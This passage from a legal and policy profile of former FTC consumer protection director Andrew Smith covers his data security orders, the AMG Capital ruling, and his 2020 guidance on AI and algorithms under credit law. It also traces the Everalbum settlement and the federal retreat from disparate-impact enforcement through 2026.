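Smith had a stronger case for his changes to data security orders, which tell a company what it must do after the FTC has accused it of poor security. The old orders mostly required a "comprehensive" security programme and an outside assessment every two years. LabMD, a medical laboratory, challenged its order, and in 2018 a federal appeals court struck it down as too vague to enforce. *New and improved*, a commentary published on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, explains the court's worry that the FTC might keep finding LabMD's programme inadequate, even after LabMD fixed it, until the agency was in effect managing the business.

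Smith's *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), a January post for the FTC's website, described changes the agency had made in seven orders during 2019. One was the Equifax order, though Smith had kept out of that case. The orders now named particular safeguards, such as encryption, staff training and controls on who can access data. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep their documents for FTC staff, and the agency could reject an assessor who did poor work. Senior officers had to certify every year that the company was complying.

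The named safeguards partly meet the court's objection, since a judge can tell whether a company encrypts its files. But the orders still require a comprehensive programme, which is the part most open to that objection. The second change looks the most useful in practice, because needing FTC approval every two years gives assessors a reason not to be lenient towards the companies that choose and pay them.

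Smith supported the third change with research, including a 2013 study that he said had found a 35 per cent lower probability of breaches where the head of information security sat in top management and had access to the board. His footnote supports a weaker claim, because it quotes the study on the involvement of "an IT executive" and on breach reports, which are not the same as breaches. Companies that promote such people may also be more careful in other ways, and the study did not test annual certificates.

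Smith also oversaw reviews of the FTC's rules and guides on endorsements, subscriptions that renew automatically, contact lenses, children's privacy and the security of financial data, according to Covington. The FTC finished only one of these, the contact lens rule, before he left. The firm adds that he led the agency's enforcement and consumer education during the COVID-19 pandemic, and he testified to Congress about the FTC's response. Covington names no cases or sums for this work, so it is hard to judge how much of it was his.

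### The AMG Capital ruling

Most of the refunds his Bureau won in court depended on how judges interpreted "permanent injunction" in Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency go straight to a federal court for an order to stop doing something. For decades appeals courts had held that a judge who could issue such an injunction could also order a company to repay its customers (restitution) or give up its profits (disgorgement). Such orders became the FTC's main way of recovering money for a first violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

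In 2019 one appeals court disagreed, overturning its own precedent. The Supreme Court took up the question the following July and eventually decided it in the FTC's suit against Scott Tucker's payday lending business. Smith had advised the defence in that case in 2012.

On 22 April 2021 the Court ruled unanimously for Tucker and reversed the award of $1.27 billion. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) explains, an injunction concerns future conduct, while restitution concerns the past. Two years after Section 13(b), Congress had also added Section 19, which allows courts to award money only under certain conditions. Congress would probably not have set those conditions if the FTC could already get the money without them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion, left it to Congress to decide whether consumers now had enough protection.

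The FTC can still stop a fraud under Section 13(b). To recover money for a first violation of Section 5, it must now win an administrative case and wait for the order to become final. It must then sue in federal court under Section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

The ruling did not affect settlements that companies had already paid, and it would have affected some of Smith's firsts more than others. The Globex case rested on the Telemarketing Sales Rule, and the FTC can still recover money when a company violates a rule of that kind or certain statutes, including the COVID-19 Consumer Protection Act. The judgment against Cure Encapsulations rested on no such rule or statute. The lawsuit against Yellowstone relied on Section 13(b), and the FTC signed and filed the settlement less than 24 hours before the Court ruled, as Murray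 (2021) noted in *Yellowstone Capital, FTC Lawsuit Results in Settlement*.

The RCG case was still open in May 2021, when the FTC asked to add a claim under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which forbids using deception to get people's bank account information. deBanked's *RCG Advances Permanently Banned From MCA Business by FTC* (2022) described this as perhaps a more difficult path, but it succeeded. RCG and its owner accepted a ban from the industry and agreed to pay more than $2.7 million. Jonathan Braun, who controlled the company and had threatened its customers, contested the case and lost the first jury trial in the FTC's history. In 2024 a court ordered him to pay $20.3 million, including nearly $17 million in civil penalties, according to the FTC. Section 13(b) had never allowed civil penalties, so using the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act worked to the FTC's advantage in this case, but it took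 nearly three years and was possible only because that statute happened to apply.

H.R. 2668, a House bill that did not become law, would have restored the lost power and let the FTC use it against conduct up to ten years old. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted any such power limited to conduct that a reasonable person would know to be dishonest.

### Return to Covington

Smith left the FTC on 29 January 2021, nine days after President Biden took office. Slaughter, who had voted against Smith's appointment, became acting chair and chose Daniel Kaufman as acting director of the Bureau, according to the State AG Report. Biden picked Chopra to run the CFPB.

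By March Smith was a partner at Covington again, working on advertising, data privacy and financial services. Laura Kim, who co-chaired the advertising practice and had spent twelve years at the FTC, said in the firm's announcement that enforcement was likely to increase under the new administration and that clients would find his insights "invaluable". The two commissioners who had opposed him were about to make his advice more useful to those clients. His return was an ordinary example of the revolving door between government and private practice, and Covington presented it as a selling point.

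Covington still listed him in May 2026. He represents companies in FTC and CFPB investigations and rulemakings, and advises on the FCRA, ECOA and the laws on debt collection, telemarketing and financial privacy. The firm describes his clients only by type, and the types are much the same as before 2018.

The FTC, before which Smith now appears as a private lawyer, has changed since he left. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the law that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Duane Morris' *US Supreme Court Invalidates For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the FTC had only two commissioners by then.

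The public record of Smith's views since 2021 is thin and consists mainly of short posts for Inside Privacy, a Covington blog. One covered a congressman's draft bill on financial data, and another the Senate's confirmation of two Republican commissioners in March 2024. A third reported that the FTC was planning a privacy rule that would also cover decisions made by algorithms. The posts are news items for clients and contain very little of Smith's own opinion.

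## The April 2020 guidance on artificial intelligence and algorithms

Smith's main public statement on AI is *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, a post he wrote for businesses on the FTC's website, dated 8 April 2020. He argued that although machine learning is new, lenders had used statistical models to automate decisions for decades under the FCRA and ECOA, so those laws already offered lessons in how to manage AI. He also drew on the FTC's 2016 report *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?* and its November 2018 hearing on algorithms, AI and predictive analytics.

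Smith called on companies to be transparent, explain their decisions, decide fairly, use sound data and models, and hold themselves accountable. Some of these points restate the law and others are only advice, but a reader can easily miss the difference because he switched freely between "must", "should" and "consider".

### Transparency and the tenant score

The first demand has the widest legal basis, because Section 5 prohibits deception in almost any business. Smith's two main examples had little to do with AI. Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, used fake profiles of attractive people to get visitors to sign up. In December 2016 its operators settled with the FTC and a group of states for about $1.6 million. The case also covered a large data breach. Devumi sold fake followers, subscribers and "likes" to people and companies that wanted to look popular online. In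 October 2019 its owner agreed to pay $250,000 of a $2.5 million judgment.

Smith concluded that a company could face the same kind of action if its chatbot misled customers about what they were dealing with. That follows because the law on deception concerns what a reasonable consumer would believe, not the technology used. But the law doesn't require a company to announce every use of AI.

He gave a similar warning about secretly collecting sensitive data to train an algorithm. His example was the FTC's allegation that Facebook told users they could opt in to facial recognition when the setting was on by default. Smith was recused from the Facebook case, but describing a public complaint in general guidance is different from working on the case.

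The last part of this demand is a duty under the FCRA. He gave the example of a landlord who buys a score from a background check company, whose AI model predicts whether someone will be a good tenant. The model uses criminal and other public records, credit history, and possibly social media use, shopping history or public photographs. Because the company assembles consumer data for housing decisions, it may be a consumer reporting agency, even if it doesn't call itself one. If the landlord turns a renter down because of the score, or charges her more, he must send her an adverse action notice. She then has the same rights as a refused borrower, so if her file lists someone else's eviction, she can dispute the entry and have it removed.

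None of these steps depends on how the company calculates the score, so a law written in 1970 works as well for machine learning as for paper files. But the notice does not explain the score. If the model lowered her score because of where she shops, and the shopping data are correct, she has nothing to dispute.

### Reasons for a refusal

Smith told companies to explain their decision whenever an algorithm denies a consumer "something of value". Only lenders have a general duty to do this, under ECOA, so he could only ask other companies to consider how they would explain a decision if a customer asked. Smith wrote that lenders need to give a specific reason, such as "you've been delinquent on your credit obligations", rather than "your score was too low". A lender that refuses somebody or offers worse terms because of a credit score must also disclose the score, its source, the range of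 possible scores and at least four factors that lowered it, in order of importance.

Smith cited the FTC's Section 5 case against CompuCredit, which marketed credit cards to people with poor credit records and used a behavioural scoring model to cut some customers' limits. The FTC alleged that the company never told customers that taking cash advances, or using the card in bars, nightclubs and massage parlours, could count against them. CompuCredit settled in December 2008 and agreed to give customers at least $114 million in redress. Smith concluded that a company may use an algorithm to change the terms of a deal if it tells the customer. The FTC applied similar reasoning to prices in August 2026. It proposed to treat the use of personal data to set individual prices, without clear disclosure, as potentially deceptive or unfair, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Proposes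 Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

Giving reasons is easy with a traditional scorecard because it adds points for each item in the applicant's file, so the lender can see where the applicant lost the most points. A machine learning model may combine thousands of items, and the effect of each can depend on the others. The lender then needs a second method to estimate which items mattered, and two sound methods can give different results. The FTC and other agencies acknowledged in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that many systems are "black boxes", sometimes even to their developers.

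Smith anticipated this objection and did not accept it as an excuse. He wrote that a lender must know what data its model uses and how the model gets from the data to a decision. In effect, a lender that can't give accurate reasons can't use the model. The CFPB told lenders the same thing in 2022, under Chopra. This rule is clear and demanding for credit, but most other businesses have no equivalent duty, so they can use a model even if it is hard to explain.

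### The test for discrimination

The demand for fairness rested mainly on ECOA, though Smith also mentioned Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. He cited no case, but wrote that the FTC could sue a company that based credit decisions on ZIP codes if this had a disparate impact on particular ethnic groups. He then described how the agency examined a model.

FTC staff first checked whether the model's inputs included ethnicity or a proxy for it, such as census tract. A lender's model might leave out race, for example, but include ZIP codes, which often track race closely.

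Staff then looked at the outcomes, whatever the inputs. If a lender approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants, for example, the approval rates would be 60 and 42 per cent, so the rate for Black applicants would be 70 per cent of the rate for white applicants. Smith gave no threshold, but a gap of that size would probably have led the FTC to look further. The agency made the same comparison for prices, such as interest rates.

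The next question was why the lender used this model. The lender might answer that the model predicts defaults well and that only 4 per cent of approved borrowers fail to repay (this figure is also invented).

Finally, staff considered whether a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same results. Suppose the lender replaces ZIP codes with records of rent payments, and the new model approves 590 white and 520 Black applicants with the same 4 per cent default rate. The lender would struggle to defend the old model, but it would have a good case for keeping it if defaults under the new one rose to 7 per cent.

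Smith advised companies to test their models for disparate impact before using them and periodically afterwards. The advice was not binding, but a lender that ignored it could break the law without knowing. Smith's emphasis had changed since 2017, when he spoke for the credit bureaus and presented credit reports as a check on human bias.

He also treated the consumer's right to see and correct data as part of fairness. He wrote that a company making important decisions with data it collected itself "should consider" giving consumers the same right.

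### Sound data and accountability

For his fourth demand, Smith returned to the FCRA, which requires reasonable procedures for accuracy. RealPage sold software that matched housing applicants to criminal records. The FTC alleged that the software could accept a record with the same last name and a merely similar first name, middle name or date of birth, so a landlord might see a stranger's conviction. In October 2018, five months into Smith's time as director, RealPage agreed to pay a $3 million penalty. The FCRA allows penalties even for a first violation. Smith warned companies that "do AI, not consumer reports" that the act might cover them too.

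He also wanted companies to validate and later revalidate their models. His standard, "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", comes from the ECOA regulation. It requires a lender to build its model by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and to adjust the model as its predictions get worse. A lender must meet this standard to use an applicant's age in a scoring system, so Smith was right to write that lending law "encourages" such models. For other businesses, the standard is only a good example.

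The fifth demand, accountability, was almost entirely advice. Smith took four questions from the 2016 report: how representative the data are, whether the model accounts for biases, how accurate its predictions are, and whether relying on big data raises ethical concerns. He suggested bringing in outside experts. He also asked developers to consider how their products could be misused, and gave the example of software that can imitate a person's voice from a five-second recording. He praised a company that vetted its users and ran such software on its own servers, where it could stop abuse.

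### The health care algorithm

Smith opened and closed the post with a *Science* study of a health care algorithm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The study used the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital to compare each patient's score with their actual health.

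The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the share of Black patients in the group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, and did not use race. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

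This is a strange example for a post built on credit law. ECOA does not cover medical care, and a right to correct the records would not have helped, because the records could be accurate. Smith's question about accuracy would not have revealed the problem either, since the algorithm predicted costs well for both races. The researchers found the bias by comparing outcomes and reduced it with a less discriminatory alternative. Those are the second and fourth steps of Smith's test for discrimination, so that test applies to other fields much better than the rest of his credit law does.

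### Section 5 and the Everalbum settlement

The post is not legally binding, so the FTC can sue a company for breaking a law that Smith described but not for ignoring his advice. Most of the detailed duties he described also apply only to eligibility decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or a flat, and don't cover much of what companies do with AI.

Section 5 of the FTC Act fills some of the gaps left by more specific laws. In January 2021, less than three weeks before Smith left, the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company turned on facial recognition by default for most users after telling them it would stay off unless they enabled it. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum used their photographs to develop facial recognition technology it sold to other businesses, and kept the photographs of people who had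 closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts, the facial data it had taken without express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs.

Everalbum paid no fine, but losing a model can cost a company more than a fine. The order also removed the profit from secretly collecting data to train an algorithm, a practice Smith had warned about nine months earlier. In the announcement, he said that facial recognition can turn photographs of loved ones into sensitive biometric data, and called keeping companies to their promises about such data a high priority. Chopra, often his critic, welcomed the deletion as a change from settlements that had let companies keep such algorithms. Four years later, the FTC (2025) still included Everalbum in a summary of its AI work.

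Everalbum was a deception case, and deception is harder to prove against a company that makes no promises. Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, and in December 2023 the FTC used that prohibition against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Chopra wanted to go further and treat discrimination itself as unfair. In October 2020 he called Section 5 "an important gap-filler to combat discrimination across the economy". The FTC later quoted and rejected those words in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. Smith had not claimed this power in his post, where he tied discrimination in lending to ECOA.

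### From the 2021 post to the removals of 2025

The agency adopted Chopra's view soon after Smith left. In April 2021, with Slaughter as acting chair, it published a second post on AI that cited Smith's, according to EPIC's *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act* (2021). In a sharper tone, the FTC warned companies to hold themselves accountable, "or be ready for the FTC to do it for you". It also broadened its legal basis, now arguing that Section 5 prohibits biased algorithms even where ECOA does not apply, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*.

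The commissioners first used this theory in October 2022, against the car dealer Passport Automotive, and both Republicans dissented from that part of the case. The FTC never had to defend the theory before a judge. It might well have lost, because in 2023 a federal court in Texas rejected the CFPB's attempt to apply a nearly identical statute to discrimination.

In March 2025, after President Trump returned to office, the FTC took down four years of business guidance posts from the period when Democrats led the agency, including posts on AI, Common Dreams reported. Smith's post predates that period and was on the FTC's website in May 2024, so it is probably still online.

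In July 2026 the FTC proposed a different use of Section 5, a policy statement under which AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons could be deceiving consumers. The proposal followed an executive order about state laws that lead developers to alter their models' outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the plan would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which answers are accurate enough. It also said the plan would exceed the FTC's powers under Section 5 and was vague enough to invite improper pressure on developers (EFF 2026). Free Press, a media advocacy group, warned in *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* that the threat extends to models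 that correct for bias. If so, a developer could get into trouble for correcting for bias, the subject of one of Smith's four questions.

### Disparate impact in lending since 2025

The federal government has abandoned disparate impact, the test for discrimination that Smith described. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give it the lowest possible priority. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from the ECOA regulation, and on 22 April 2026 it adopted the proposal unchanged. It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. By then the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In June the Justice Department concluded that ECOA prohibits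 only intentional discrimination.

The FTC followed in August, when its two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to stop bringing disparate impact claims under any law and discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. The agency will still sue lenders under ECOA for intentional discrimination. It also agreed to relax some obligations in three earlier settlements with car dealers or people connected to them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in the FTC's announcement that the Commission "never had authority to impose disparate-impact liability". Smith had described that authority as routine six years earlier, under a Republican chairman in Trump's first term.

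The legal argument for the change is respectable. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions and such coverage fits the law's purpose. Unlike the Fair Housing Act, ECOA has no such wording. Some district courts have allowed disparate-impact claims under ECOA, but according to the FTC no appeals court has done so, and none of the decisions applied the 2015 test. The question is therefore still open, and Ferguson's "never" goes further than that.

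The FTC's practical objections apply less well to Smith's version of the test. The agency argued that fear of liability pushes businesses into racial balancing, and that its own recent claims under Section 5 left defendants almost no way to justify a practice. But under Smith's test, a lender could justify its model, and an alternative counted only if it would achieve the same results. Those conditions are close to the limits the Justice Department proposed in June 2026 to keep disparate impact in employment law constitutional. The FTC's objection to the evidence was stronger. Lenders generally can't ask applicants about race except for mortgages, so regulators often guess it from surnames and addresses, with high error rates for minorities.

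The weakest part of the FTC's case is its claim that disparate impact serves no useful purpose because the law already prohibits intentional discrimination. Nobody intended the health care algorithm to favour white patients, so an inquiry into motives would have found nothing. A lender's model can also discriminate without anyone intending it.

Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. It remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advised lenders not to drop the analysis altogether. States are now involved in the dispute. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reported the industry's complaint that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids.

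Civil rights groups are also challenging the CFPB's rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls theirs the second such suit. Even if they win, the FTC could keep refusing to bring disparate impact cases, because its policy is based on its own reading of ECOA and on the President's order.
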